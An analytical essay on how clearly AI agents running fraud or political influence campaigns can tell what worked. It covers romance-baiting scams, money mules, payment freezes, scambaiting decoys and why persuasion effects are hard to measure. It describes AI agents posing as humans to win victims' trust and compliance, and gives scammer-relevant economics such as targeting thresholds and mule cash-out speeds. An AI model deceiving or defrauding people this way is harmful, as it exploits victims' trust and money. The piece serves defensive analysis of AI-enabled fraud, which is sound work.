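# Feedback clarity in AI-run fraud, persuasion and influence operations

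## What makes feedback clear, and why does an AI agent need it?

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a large language model, that takes a series of actions towards a goal with little human supervision. Fraudsters and political propagandists already use language models to write their messages, and agents could take over much more of the work. Feedback clarity is how easily an agent can tell, from what it observes afterwards, which of its actions worked. An agent can make many more attempts than a person, but it learns less from them when the results are unclear.

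Suppose two AI agents start work on the same day. One writes to strangers, wins their trust and asks for a payment. The other runs a few hundred social media accounts and spreads a claim about a candidate. A week later, the scam agent can tell who paid and how much, though banks may still reverse some payments. The political agent has view counts, some likes and a few replies, but most viewers haven't responded. It can't tell whether anyone has started to believe the claim, and the election is months away.

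People already run both kinds of operation with AI help. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam, probably run from Cambodia, whose staff used ChatGPT to write daily reports on each victim's status and the final sum they hoped to extract. The staff marked a case closed once the victim had sent as much as possible. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a Chinese team whose work reports called for repeated testing of topics, formats and audiences. Most of the posts OpenAI traced drew little or no visible engagement, so such tests would have had little engagement to measure.

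It is less certain how much of this an agent can do alone. In the experiment reported in *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), 22 people each chatted with a human operator and with a language-model agent posing as a human. The agent got 46% of them to comply with a request, and the human operator got 18%. The sample is small, but the result makes scam agents a realistic prospect. The consultancy BCG projects swarms of scam agents that each try different tactics and share the ones that got victims to transfer money. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues project political agents that run millions of small experiments and spread the winning variants. They add the condition "with sufficient signals", which is much harder to meet in politics than in fraud.

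### Terms

Fraud is deceiving a person or organisation to obtain money or something worth money. *Organized Fraud* (Skidmore, 2024), a paper for the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, also includes a financial or other material benefit in its definition. *Fraud 101*, from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), begins with a broader definition that covers any deception aimed at a gain. The narrower definition distinguishes fraud from political lies, which also aim at a kind of gain.

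Persuasion is changing what a person believes or does by communicating with them, openly or covertly. An influence operation is an organised and at least partly covert effort to shape public debate or political decisions. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) treats an operation as covert when the actors hide who they are or what they intend. Fraud and persuasion overlap, since a romance scammer persuades at every step, but they differ in outcome. The outcome is the result the operator wants, which is money they get to keep in fraud and a changed belief or vote in persuasion.

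A feedback signal is anything an agent can observe after acting that indicates whether the action worked. When the outcome is hard to observe, the agent has to use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. In politics the usual proxies are engagement metrics, the counts of views, clicks, likes, comments, shares and follows that a platform records. In fraud, a proxy might be the number of banking passwords harvested. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, counts an attack as a failure if the attacker gets the passwords but cannot irreversibly move the money. An agent that scored itself on passwords would wrongly rate that attack a success. *The Verification Horizon*, which deals with coding agents, argues that every check people can build is only a proxy for what they want, and that training a model against the check widens the gap between the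 two.

### Six properties of a signal

*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, by the AI researcher Wei, is the closest precedent for a list of such properties. Wei's "law" is that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Verification is easy when people agree on what a good answer is, checking takes seconds, many answers can be checked at once, the check tracks quality closely, and answers can be ranked. Wei has puzzles and code in mind, where nobody tampers with the answer key and each answer gets its own grade. Fraudsters and propagandists work among other people, so the list for them has to be slightly different.

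Some outcomes never reach the agent. Under a secret ballot, for example, a post may change a vote, but only the voter will know. In *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025) study agents with this problem, where a separate "monitor" determines which rewards the agent sees. In one of their examples, going right leads to a snake and going up leads to gold bars. Going left leads either to a snake or to a treasure chest worth more than the gold, but the agent can never observe which. After enough tries, their cautious agent assumes that left leads to the snake and goes up for the gold, even if left actually leads to the chest.

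Clarity also depends on how quickly results arrive. Wei's example is a new diet, which anyone can propose in a sentence but which takes years to test. An agent that must see one result before choosing its next move gets 365 rounds a year if the result takes a day, and two if it takes six months. Other things also happen in those six months, and any of them may have caused the result.

Noise is the gap between what the signal shows and what happened. For example, some people who score high on an employer's hiring test will do the job badly. Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, call an environment "kind" if such errors are random, because random errors tend to cancel over many cases. In a "wicked" environment the feedback is systematically off, and a larger sample might not help. They retell the story of a New York physician who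 felt patients' tongues to diagnose typhoid early, and whose predictions kept coming true because his hands were spreading the disease.

Clear feedback also shows which action produced a result. Working this out when there are many actions is called credit assignment, and an example from a Russian-linked content farm shows how it can go wrong. One of the farm's users generated seven tweets from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X. The most-viewed tweet had over 150,000 views and the least-viewed had 57. An agent comparing the texts would conclude that one wording was thousands of times better, but the most-viewed tweet came from an account with over 600,000 followers and the least-viewed from one with 827. Credit assignment depends on the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the action. An agent has to know or estimate this before it can claim any effect.

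Other people may fake the feedback. A restaurant owner who judges a new dish by online reviews can be misled by a rival who buys bad ones. Scammers have the same problem with any sign of success other than the payment itself. BCG advises banks to create fake customers as scam targets, so an eager reply may come from a decoy.

Finally, some feedback costs money to collect. A view counter is free to read, while a survey that asks people what they believe costs money for every respondent. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) describes a toy problem in which an agent sees its rewards only after pressing a button that turns monitoring on, and it takes a penalty for as long as monitoring stays on. The agent does best by collecting the reward with monitoring off, but it has to turn monitoring on first to learn this. In practice, cheap proxies such as view counts are checked constantly, while outcomes such as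 changes in belief are rarely measured.

### Three uses of feedback

An agent uses feedback to decide when to stop, to shift effort to what works, and to improve its methods. A signal can be good enough for one of these uses but useless for another.

To know when to stop, an agent needs one sign of success that it can trust. Someone trying keys in a lock stops when the door opens. An agent running a political influence campaign gets no such clear sign, so it may keep posting long after one of its posts has worked, or give up the day before it would have sent one that did.

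An agent can decide where to shift its effort using comparisons that are right only on average, but it needs many of them. Herley describes the problem this creates for a scammer. When viable victims are rare, he can't profit unless he picks them out accurately, and he can learn to do that only by finding many of them. He could instead try everyone, but if 1% of people are viable, that pays only when the gain from a success exceeds 99 times the cost of an attempt. Cheap agents ease this problem. BCG estimates that automation could cut the cost of running scams by 90% or more. By Herley's formula, a tenfold cut would let the same scammer try everyone at a profit when only about one person in a thousand is viable, and he would learn from each attempt.

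Improving the method is the most demanding use of feedback, because the agent has to assign credit within a single attempt. *GraphHCA* (2026) explains that many tasks give a language-model agent one score at the end, and the agent must work out how each earlier decision contributed. *Learning from Environmental Feedback* (2026) points out that giving every step the final score during training reinforces useless steps in successful attempts and suppresses useful steps in failed ones. In a scam of forty messages that ends in a payment, perhaps only three messages mattered. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) notes that researchers had evaluated their methods on sequences of 5 to 30 turns, and calls the problem largely unsolved when the final reward is itself uncertain, meaning subjective or delayed indefinitely. The political agent faces this kind of reward.

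An operator without feedback loses all three uses, though a message can do harm whether or not its sender ever hears of it.

### Retrying

Let each attempt succeed with probability p, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 63% after 100 attempts, 95% after 300, and 99% after 459. Persistence therefore looks very powerful in a machine that does not tire.

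It matters a good deal whether the attempts are independent. Suppose the agent has one method, which is equally likely to work 2% of the time or never. The average success rate is still 1%, but the chance of at least one success in 300 attempts is only about 50%, because there is an even chance that the agent is repeating a method that never works.

More important, the formula gives the chance that a success occurs, not the chance that the agent notices it. If the agent detects only one success in ten, its chance of detecting any in 300 attempts falls from 95% to about 26%. Language models show the same gap between producing a correct answer and identifying it on mathematics problems. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), models generated 10,000 answers to each problem, and for many problems correct answers appeared but were rare. Choosing the most common answer, a standard method when there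 is no answer key, tends to miss these rare correct answers.

### A noisy check

Missed successes are half of the trouble, and false alarms are the other half. Take a method that succeeds 1% of the time and a check that catches 90% of successes but also fires on 5% of failures. Over 10,000 attempts the expected counts are these:

| | Check fires | Check stays silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes | 90 | 10 | 100 |
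| Failures | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Of the 585 apparent successes, only 90, or about 15%, are real. The check is reasonably good, but failures outnumber successes 99 to 1, so even a small error rate on failures produces far more false successes than real ones. If 10% of attempts succeeded, the same check would be right about two times in three when it reported a success. When the check reports no success, that result is informative even at a 1% success rate, because only about one in a thousand of those attempts actually succeeded.

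This check is a poor guide to when to stop. It signals success on average once every 17 attempts, while a real success comes once every hundred, so an agent that stops at the first signal will usually stop before it has a real success. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) proves that the more tries a problem takes to produce its first apparent success, the larger the expected share of apparent successes that are false. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) simulates the harm from false successes, using code that passes its tests but has hidden bugs. When a false success did four times as much harm as a real one did good, the best number of tries was five or fewer for all four models studied.

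The same check is quite usable for shifting effort. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of noisy checks in model training, measures a check's value by Youden's index, which is one minus its two error rates. Here that is 1 − 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.85, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write Python code using deliberately corrupted checks. Accuracy rose when the index was above zero and fell when it was below. In their theory, when the index is above zero, noise mostly slows learning without changing the final result. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports a similar pattern, mostly from single training runs. Peak test scores were 0.892 with both error rates at 5%, 0.869 at 30% and 0.781 at 50%.

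But the slowing can be severe. An agent with a perfect check needs roughly 2,300 attempts on each of two methods to have an 80% chance of telling one that succeeds 2% of the time from one that succeeds 1% of the time. With the noisy check, it needs about 12,800 attempts on each.

All of this assumes that the check errs equally often whichever method the agent uses, which is unlikely with engagement metrics. Suppose a calm post persuades 1% of its readers and an angry one persuades 0.5%, and the agent measures success by counting reactions. For both posts, 90% of the persuaded readers react, but so do 5% of the unpersuaded readers of the calm post and 10% of those of the angry one. Per 10,000 readers, the calm post shows 585 apparent successes and the angry one 1,040. The agent will shift its effort to the angry post, which is less persuasive, and more data will make it more confident in that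 choice.

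## How clearly does a payment show that a scam has worked?

A payment is the clearest feedback a scammer gets. People answer strangers' messages out of boredom, politeness or mischief, but few send a stranger thousands of dollars unless they believe the story. But the payment can arrive months after the message that convinced the victim, and the scammer can lose the money after receiving it.

Both problems are severe in romance-baiting scams, where the scammer befriends or courts someone online, then steers them into a fake investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* divides these scams into stages called the hook, the line and the sinker.

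### From the first message to the money

In the hook stage, operators message large numbers of strangers, for example with a text that seems meant for someone else. They ask whoever answers about work, family and investing, and drop people who seem poor, doubtful or slow to reply. In the line stage, they write to the victim every day for weeks or months, build affection, and gradually mention their own success as investors. In the sinker stage, they get the victim to put money into a fake trading platform. The platform displays profits, and the operators often let the victim withdraw a little real money to make it convincing. They then press for much larger deposits. When the victim tries to take the money out, they demand fees and eventually vanish.

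Because victims can withdraw money early on, a first deposit is weaker evidence that the scam has worked than it looks. The victim may only be testing the platform and may take the money back and leave. In that case, an agent that counted deposits would record a success even though the operation had earned nothing. A second, larger deposit is much better evidence that the victim believes in the platform.

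The signals along the way differ on all six properties of clear feedback:

| | Reply | Trust | First deposit | Money kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it reach the agent? | Yes | Only through the victim's messages | Yes | Yes, if whoever moves the money reports it |
| Speed | Minutes to days | Weeks or months | Weeks or months | Hours to weeks after the payment |
| Noise | High, since most people who reply never pay | High | Moderate | Low |
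| Which action caused it? | The opening message | Any of hundreds of messages | Any of hundreds of messages, or the platform | All of these, plus banks and money launderers |
| Can others fake it? | Easily | Easily | At some expense | Hardly |
| Cost of collecting it | Very low | Weeks of conversation | The platform, and any money paid back | Laundering fees |

If a scam takes two months from the first message to a large payment, an agent that waits for payments before changing its script gets only six rounds a year. It can test many scripts at once on thousands of people, so each round's results may be precise, but it can't build on the best script until the round ends. To revise its scripts sooner, it has to judge them by replies or apparent trust.

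Credit assignment is also hard, partly because scam companies divide the work. Insiders told the researchers that low-level workers always handle the hook and the line, and must hand victims to senior managers after winning their trust. An AI agent doing the low-level work would see the handover but might never learn what the victim paid. If the victim paid nothing, the cause could be the weeks of chat or the manager's pitch.

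### The romance-baiting study

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* reports interviews conducted between 2022 and 2025 with 145 insiders, mainly from scam compounds in Southeast Asia, and five victims. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level scammers, most of them survivors of trafficking. The other 30 included team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists. The researchers also tested whether an AI agent could do the conversational work.

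The researchers mapped one division in Myanmar, with about 300 staff, using floor plans sketched by trafficking victims and staffing data confirmed by HR personnel. In that division, 87% of the staff worked on the hook and the line, which consist mostly of scripted text conversations. The other 13% handled the sinker, management, money laundering and technical work. The split may differ elsewhere, but it explains why a scam company would want to automate the chatting first.

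The trial that compared an AI agent with human operators simulated the line stage. The researchers enrolled 32 volunteers, and 10 dropped out. The other 22 chatted with both partners on WhatsApp for seven days and believed both were people. The human partner was a university employee with six hours of training in the scammers' tactics. The AI agent was built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which newer models have long since surpassed. The agent added typing mistakes, delayed its answers and restarted the conversation after long silences.

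On the seventh day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless mobile app. About ten people (46%) complied with the AI's request, and about four (18%) complied with the human's. Participants also filled in questionnaires about both partners, which showed higher overall trust in the AI (p = 0.007). The difference was clearest for emotional trust. The AI also scored higher on reliability, but that difference could more easily have been due to chance (p = 0.076).

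The trial measured trust and compliance with a free request, and nobody paid anything. Installing an app takes a minute, while a romance-baiting victim may hand over their savings, so the 46% figure doesn't estimate how many people would pay. The AI recommended a productivity app and the humans recommended a puzzle app, which may explain some of the gap. The human partners also lacked the months of practice that real scammers have. Participants had agreed to chat with each partner for at least 15 minutes a day, so the trial can't show how many people would have ignored the first message or stopped replying.

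The researchers could ask participants how much they trusted each partner, but a scammer has to infer trust from the messages. In this trial, a scammer who judged by message volume would have guessed right, because participants sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the AI partner, which also got more compliance. Message volume is a less reliable guide when some of the people replying are only pretending to be victims.

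### Money received and money kept

Scammers usually need a money mule, someone who receives stolen money in their own bank account and sends it on, often without knowing where it came from. Florêncio and Herley (2010), in *Phishing and Money Mules*, explain that the mule turns a transfer the bank can reverse into one it can't.

In an example from Florêncio and Herley, an attacker with a stolen password sends $100 from the victim's account to a mule, who keeps $10 and wires $90 abroad. When the victim notices, the bank restores the victim's $100 and takes $100 back from the mule. The mule ends up $90 poorer, and the attacker still has the $90. If the bank had acted before the mule sent the wire, the attacker would have had nothing, even though the $100 had reached the mule's account. Florêncio and Herley conclude that the shortage of mules limits this kind of fraud more than the supply of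 stolen passwords does.

Their example concerns payments that the victim never authorised. In a romance-baiting scam the victim sends the money willingly, and US banks seldom refund such payments. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (Satyam, Siadati and colleagues, 2026) cites a US Senate investigation which found that the three largest banks that own the payment network Zelle reimbursed victims of such scams 12% of the time in 2023. Even a refund may not take money from the scammer, because the bank may pay it from its own funds. In a chargeback, by contrast, the card company takes the disputed payment back from whoever received it, which can happen weeks after the sale.

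With bank transfers, the scammer usually finds out quickly whether the money has got away. The think tank RUSI's *Following the Fraud* used data from Lloyds Bank to trace how money leaves the accounts of known mules. *Money Mule Accounts*, a blog post by the fraud-prevention vendor Outseer, reports that RUSI found nearly 28% of the money left within 15 minutes, a further 25% left within an hour, and less than 15% remained after 24 hours.

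The best current figures on recovery come from the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. An FBI team asks the receiving bank to freeze a suspicious transfer, and can follow the money to a second account if it has already moved. In 2025 the team handled 3,900 cases in which scammers had tried to take $1.16 billion, and it got $679 million (58%) frozen. The FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process* puts the rate for transfers within the United States at 61%. Subtracting the domestic cases leaves about 52% for transfers abroad.

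Those rates apply only to the cases the team took on. The frozen $679 million is about 3% of the $20.9 billion in losses that people reported to the center that year. Banks also stop and recall transfers without the FBI's help, so the full share is higher. Still, a scammer who has received a payment will probably keep most of it.

A scammer may lose a payment for reasons unrelated to the message that persuaded the victim to send it. In March 2025, the FBI team froze an account after a senior citizen in Missouri wired over $1.3 million to it while buying a property. The account's owner had fallen for a different scam and had instructions to send $1 million on to Hong Kong. A month later, a city government in Oregon wired over $6 million to the same account. Because of the earlier freeze, the receiving bank alerted the city's bank, which recalled the wire.

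The scammers deceived the city but lost the money because of the account they used. An agent that judged its messages by the money it kept would count this one as a failure and might drop a script that worked. If it judged them by the money it received, it would rate the script correctly but overestimate its income. The recall may also mean that someone has detected the operation.

The FBI also interrupts scams before the next payment. Its Operation Level Up contacts people who are sending money to fake cryptocurrency investments. In 2025 it notified 3,780 of them, 78% of whom hadn't realised they were being scammed. When a victim falls silent after the FBI contacts them, the scammer can't easily tell whether the victim was warned, lost interest or ran out of money.

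Laundering also makes the scammer's income a noisier measure of whether a scam worked. Florêncio and Herley point out that a mule who receives a large sum may be tempted to keep all of it. If the mule does, the scammer's income falls even though the victim paid in full.

A payment may be part of a police sting, in which officers pose as a victim, or work with a real one, and let the payment go ahead so that they can follow the money or arrest whoever collects it. Scams that send a courier to collect cash or gold give police an obvious opportunity to do this. The FBI received about 725 complaints about gold couriers in 2025, with losses of $312 million. An agent that judges success only by payments would count a sting as a success until the arrest.

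### False leads

Most people who answer a scammer will never pay. Herley uses this to explain why so many scam emails contain absurd stories about West African fortunes. Sending the email costs almost nothing, but each reply leads to a long correspondence, which is wasted effort if the person backs out. An absurd story puts off nearly everyone except the most gullible, who are also the most likely to pay. Popular Science's *Those Nigerian Scam Emails Spin an Outrageous Yarn for a Reason* (2012) quotes Herley's prediction that a more believable email would bring more replies, including more from people who would pay, but less profit.

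Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose a scammer gains $1,000 from each person who pays and spends $20 of effort on each person who replies but doesn't:

| | Believable email | Absurd email |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 1,000 | 100 |
| People who pay | 12 | 8 |
| Profit if a false lead costs $20 | −$7,760 | $6,160 |
| Profit if a false lead costs $2 | $10,024 | $7,816 |

The believable email gets ten times as many replies as the absurd one, but it loses money when each false lead costs $20. At that cost, an agent that chose its opening message by counting replies would choose the wrong one. At $2 per false lead, the believable email makes more money. If AI agents make correspondence as cheap as BCG predicts, the reason Herley gives for scammers telling an absurd story becomes much weaker, and scam emails may become harder to recognise.

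Herley also works out how selective a scammer should be. Let d be the share of people who would pay, G the gain from one of them, and C the cost of pursuing someone who won't pay. The scammer ranks people by how promising they look and works down the list. The true positive rate is the share of payers he has pursued so far, and the false positive rate is the share of non-payers. He makes the most money by stopping at the point where

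(increase in true positive rate) / (increase in false positive rate) = ((1 − d) / d) × (C / G)

Beyond that point, the extra non-payers cost more than the extra payers bring in. In one of Herley's examples, the scammer can rank a random payer above a random non-payer 90% of the time, and G is nine times C. If 10% of people would pay, the right-hand side equals 1, and he should pursue about a quarter of the population, which includes 82% of the payers. If only 1% would pay, the right-hand side rises to 11, and with the same ranking ability he should pursue a group that includes only about a third of the payers. The tenfold drop in payers therefore cuts the number he finds by a factor of about 24.

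Herley's argument is a model, and its weakest point is the evidence. Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects that Herley has no data on which emails succeed. Perhaps most Nigerian emails come from beginners who choose the format because it is cheap and familiar and who rarely make any money, while a few scammers with better stories do well. Herley shows that an absurd story can be profitable, but scammers may never have compared it with other stories.

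Defenders can create false leads on purpose, as Herley suggests. Scambaiters pretend to fall for scams, usually to waste scammers' time, gather information about them or entertain an audience. *Beyond the Prank* (2026) describes how they use fake personas, prepared scripts and virtual machines, which are simulated computers that a scammer can "take over" without doing harm. Language models can now play the victim too. *Victim as a Service* (Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that can keep an online scammer talking over the long periods these scams take. Scammers' routines include milestones that a victim has to pass, so the system has to pass each one or give an excuse.

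*Send to which account?* (Siadati, Jafarian and Jafarikhah, 2025) studies five months of emails between real scammers and a decoy system that posed as a victim. A language model wrote the system's replies and a human operator reviewed them. The system contacted 2,638 addresses that scammers had used, and 1,285 of them answered. In 466 cases the scammer revealed the account where the "victim" should send money. Half of these disclosures came within 3.3 days of the first email.

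In each of those 466 cases, the scammer had apparently found someone ready to pay. Decoys can therefore fake every signal before the final payment, including a request for the account number, but they can't fake the payment without spending real money. A defender could afford some small first deposits, especially since romance-baiting scammers often pay these back, but large payments to thousands of scammers would defeat the purpose of keeping money from them.

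A scammer who knows about decoys will start to doubt genuine victims as well. *The Imitation Game* (2025), which describes an AI system that talked to 53 sellers of illicit services on Telegram, lists this uncertainty among the benefits of decoys. Satyam and colleagues model it with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence. If p is the scammer's current belief that the other person is a genuine victim, then after a new message it becomes

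p × P(message | victim) / [p × P(message | victim) + (1 − p) × P(message | decoy)]

Suppose 30% of the people a scammer talks to are decoys, so the scammer begins 70% sure that a new contact is a real victim. The contact then asks a question that decoys are twice as likely as victims to ask. The scammer's confidence falls to 54%, then to 37% after a second question like it. Giving up at this point may lose a payment from a real victim, but the scammer may lose a mule account by carrying on with a decoy.

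### Do payment holds and decoys hurt scammers?

Payment holds clearly take money away from scammers, but it is much less clear that they make scammers steal less. Losses reported to the FBI's complaint center rose 26% in 2025, though they might have risen further without the freezes. The FBI's count of frozen money doesn't show whether scammers gave up, switched to other payment methods or looked for more victims to make up the difference.

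Holds also do little about the scams with the slowest and largest payments. People over 60 filed almost 17,000 complaints about investment fraud in 2025, and the FBI's recovery team opened 64 cases for such victims. Warning victims may do more. The FBI estimates that Operation Level Up saved the people it contacted in 2025 about $226 million, or roughly $60,000 each. The total is about 3% of the $7.2 billion that people reported losing to cryptocurrency investment fraud, and it rests on an assumption about how much the people contacted would otherwise have sent.

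The measurements for decoys stop earlier. In the deployment that Siadati and colleagues studied, scammers wrote 9,320 messages to people who didn't exist, and the operators passed their account details to banks and the authorities. So decoys can waste scammers' time and expose their accounts, but a disclosed account hurts a scammer only if a bank closes it in time. *Beyond the Prank* notes that scambaiters have reportedly helped police with major investigations, and that their wider effect is hard to quantify.

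Satyam and colleagues tried to fill this gap with a simulation. Their scammer gains 100 points when a real victim pays, loses 5 for each turn of conversation with a decoy, and loses 20 for abandoning a conversation. The scammer also knows what share of contacts are decoys. As that share rose, average profit fell, turning negative between 55% and 60%. At 80%, the scammer abandoned 78% of all conversations. Decoys used up scammers' time but didn't make them worse at deceiving real people, since through most of the range they still got money from about half of the real victims they talked to.

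A share of 55% to 60% means more decoys than real victims, which would be hard for defenders to achieve. The threshold also depends on the points the researchers chose, and they warn against reading it as a forecast. Their simulated population contains only victims and decoys, so it leaves out ordinary people who reply but never pay.

AI agents would probably push the threshold higher. When the simulated scammer's cost per turn fell to an eighth, average profit rose from 29 to 40 points, and the scammer stopped abandoning conversations. When the same number of decoys had to cover eight times as many contacts, profit rose from 27 to 52. Contacting people eight times as fast made very little difference, because every simulated campaign ended when its 50 mule accounts ran out, which took about two hours at the fast rate and sixteen at the normal one. Real scammers can recruit new mules, which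 the model doesn't allow, but the result is consistent with Florêncio and Herley's view that mules are the bottleneck. If they are right, decoys do the most damage by exposing mule accounts, and the time decoys waste will matter less as AI conversation gets cheaper.

### How much of this do AI agents already do?

In 2025 the FBI's complaint center received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million. These made up about 2% of all complaints and 4% of all losses. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of the AI-related losses. The true figure for AI-assisted fraud is probably higher, because many victims don't realise that AI was involved. But the reported total includes scams that used cloned voices, fake celebrity videos and chatbot-drafted emails, so it is a poor measure of how much fraud AI agents run by themselves.

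The non-profit research group C4ADS (2026) worked with the Associated Press to examine software used by scammers in Myanmar and the Philippines. One product handles conversations on 15 messaging platforms, writes automatic replies with AI, and tracks targets so that scammers can pass them to one another. A related product analyses the emotional tone of targets' replies, which C4ADS thinks is probably meant to check whether workers are meeting their quotas. If so, managers are already using targets' apparent trust as a proxy for money.

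The insiders in the romance-baiting study described a similar mixture. From late 2024 onwards, the researchers asked 34 of them about AI, and all 34 said they used ChatGPT in their daily work, mainly to polish messages, translate them and draft replies from the chat history. A minority described pilots in which one worker used a model to answer several victims at once. None reported that AI agents ran the whole line stage or a whole scam. The insiders said the main obstacle was cost, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than the models. They also said the sinker stage was too important to leave to anyone but senior staff.

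Some of these companies revise their methods, but the insiders described people doing it. Senior staff refine the scripts, and in some companies managers collect prompts that have worked well and give them to the workers. The study doesn't specify whether "worked well" means that victims paid or only that they kept talking. To learn from payments, an agent would need records like the daily victim reports that OpenAI found in its romance scam case. BCG, a consultancy, forecasts swarms of agents that learn this way, but none of the insiders described anything like them.

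## Why is it hard to tell whether persuasion has worked?

An agent trying to change opinions usually can't see what people believe. Even if it sees that someone's opinion has changed, it usually can't be sure that it caused the change, because people change their minds for many other reasons. By contrast, a scammer can see a large payment and be fairly sure that the scam prompted it.

### Hidden beliefs

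To learn what people think, someone has to ask them, and they may answer carelessly or say what they think the questioner wants to hear. An operator who doesn't run surveys has to rely on experience, which seems to teach little about persuasion. Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024) describes a study in which people who work for campaigns, polling firms and advocacy groups tried to predict how well 172 messages on 21 issues would work. They did no better than members of the public. If campaigning gave clear feedback, the professionals should have predicted better.

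Even direct feedback on each conversation may not help much. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had elite competitive debaters argue with members of the public by text about UK policy. AI models given the same task were more persuasive. The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters a coaching tool that showed how far each of their conversations had moved the other person's attitude, and what the AI would have written instead. After about eight hours with the tool, the debaters were 1.0 point more persuasive on a 100-point scale, a gain that could be due to chance. Each debater had only about 20 past conversations to learn from, and the attitude change in any one of them could have had many causes.

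### The missing counterfactual

Suppose support for a policy rises from 50% to 53% during a campaign. The campaign may have produced all of the rise or none of it. It may even have backfired, if support would have reached 55% without it. An operator who knew every voter's opinion before and after the campaign would see the same 3-point rise in each case.

The usual remedy is a randomised experiment, in which chance decides who gets the message and the people who don't get it show what would have happened anyway. Without randomisation, the people who see a message tend to differ from those who don't, and that difference can be much larger than the message's effect. Lewis and Rao (2013), in *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, give the example of an online ad that costs half a cent to show and earns $30 on each extra sale. It breaks even if one in 6,000 viewers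 buys because of it. If viewers were already 10 percentage points more likely to buy than non-viewers, because the advertiser aimed the ad at likely customers, that gap would be about 600 times the effect the ad needs to break even. Yet Lewis and Rao quote the president of comScore, a large data provider for advertisers, who called comparing the purchases of viewers and non-viewers "straightforward" and had used the method to report a 300% improvement.

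### Small effects and large samples

Randomisation removes this bias, but chance differences between the groups remain. Statistical power is the chance that an experiment of a given size detects an effect of a given size, and researchers usually aim for 80%. They also usually accept a 5% risk of a false alarm when the message has no effect. Let p₁ be the share of the comparison group who support a policy, and p₂ the share among people who got the message. The number of people needed in each group is then about

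n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For a shift from 50% to 51%, this gives 7.84 × 0.4999 / 0.0001, or about 39,000 people in each group. Other shifts need very different numbers:

| Shift in support | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| 50% to 71% | 80 |
| 50% to 60% | 380 |
| 50% to 55% | 1,600 |
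| 50% to 51% | 39,000 |
| 50% to 50.1% | 3.9 million |

An effect one-tenth the size needs a hundred times as many people to detect, because the formula divides by the square of the effect. Choosing between two messages that both work is harder still. An agent needs nearly a million people per group to tell a message that moves opinion by 1 point from one that moves it by 1.2.

The number of people needed for a test also depends on how many would act without the message. If only 0.1% would do so and the message raises this to 1.1%, fewer than 1,000 people per group are enough to detect the same 1-point rise. Almost nobody pays a scammer unprompted, so the scammer needs no comparison group to know that the scam caused a payment.

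Advertisers are much better placed than propagandists to measure persuasion, because they can see their sales and openly run huge experiments, but they still struggle to do it. *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2015) analysed 25 experiments with large US retailers and brokerages, covering $2.8 million of advertising. The median confidence interval for a campaign's return, meaning the range of returns that fit the data reasonably well, was over 100 percentage points wide. A campaign that seemed to return 10% might have lost 40% or earned 60%.

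An advertising campaign's effect is hard to detect because people's spending varies so much. In the typical retail campaign that Lewis and Rao describe, customers spent $7 on average over two weeks. The standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals differ, was $75, because people bought rarely but spent a lot when they did. To earn a 25% return, the campaign had to raise average spending by 35 cents. An experiment on 2 million people would usually detect that increase, but one on 200,000 would miss it about three times in four. Only three of the 25 experiments they analyzed could reliably distinguish a 50% return from breaking even.

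With so little feedback, bad decisions can go uncorrected for years. Lewis and Rao found that otherwise similar firms in the same industry spent very different amounts on advertising, as one would expect if none of them knew what worked. They caution that small firms and new products may be different, because an ad's effect is easier to see when almost nobody would buy the product without it.

### Fading effects

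Whether persuasion appears to have worked also depends on when attitudes are measured. Hackenburg and colleagues measured attitudes on UK policy immediately after each conversation, then surveyed 2,782 of the participants again five to ten months later. Talking to an AI initially moved their attitudes 12.9 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did, but only 1.9 points of that effect remained at the follow-up. The effect of human persuaders fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero.

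An operator who wants votes in November but measures opinions in March will overestimate how much of the effect is left by election day. Waiting until November gives a more relevant answer but leaves no time to use it. It also requires a far larger survey, because detecting a 1.9-point effect takes about 46 times as many people as detecting a 12.9-point one.

### Russia's 2016 Twitter campaign

During an election, any one message also competes with thousands of others. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, studied an influence operation that used accounts impersonating Americans before the 2016 presidential election. The Internet Research Agency, an organisation closely linked to the Russian government, ran the operation.

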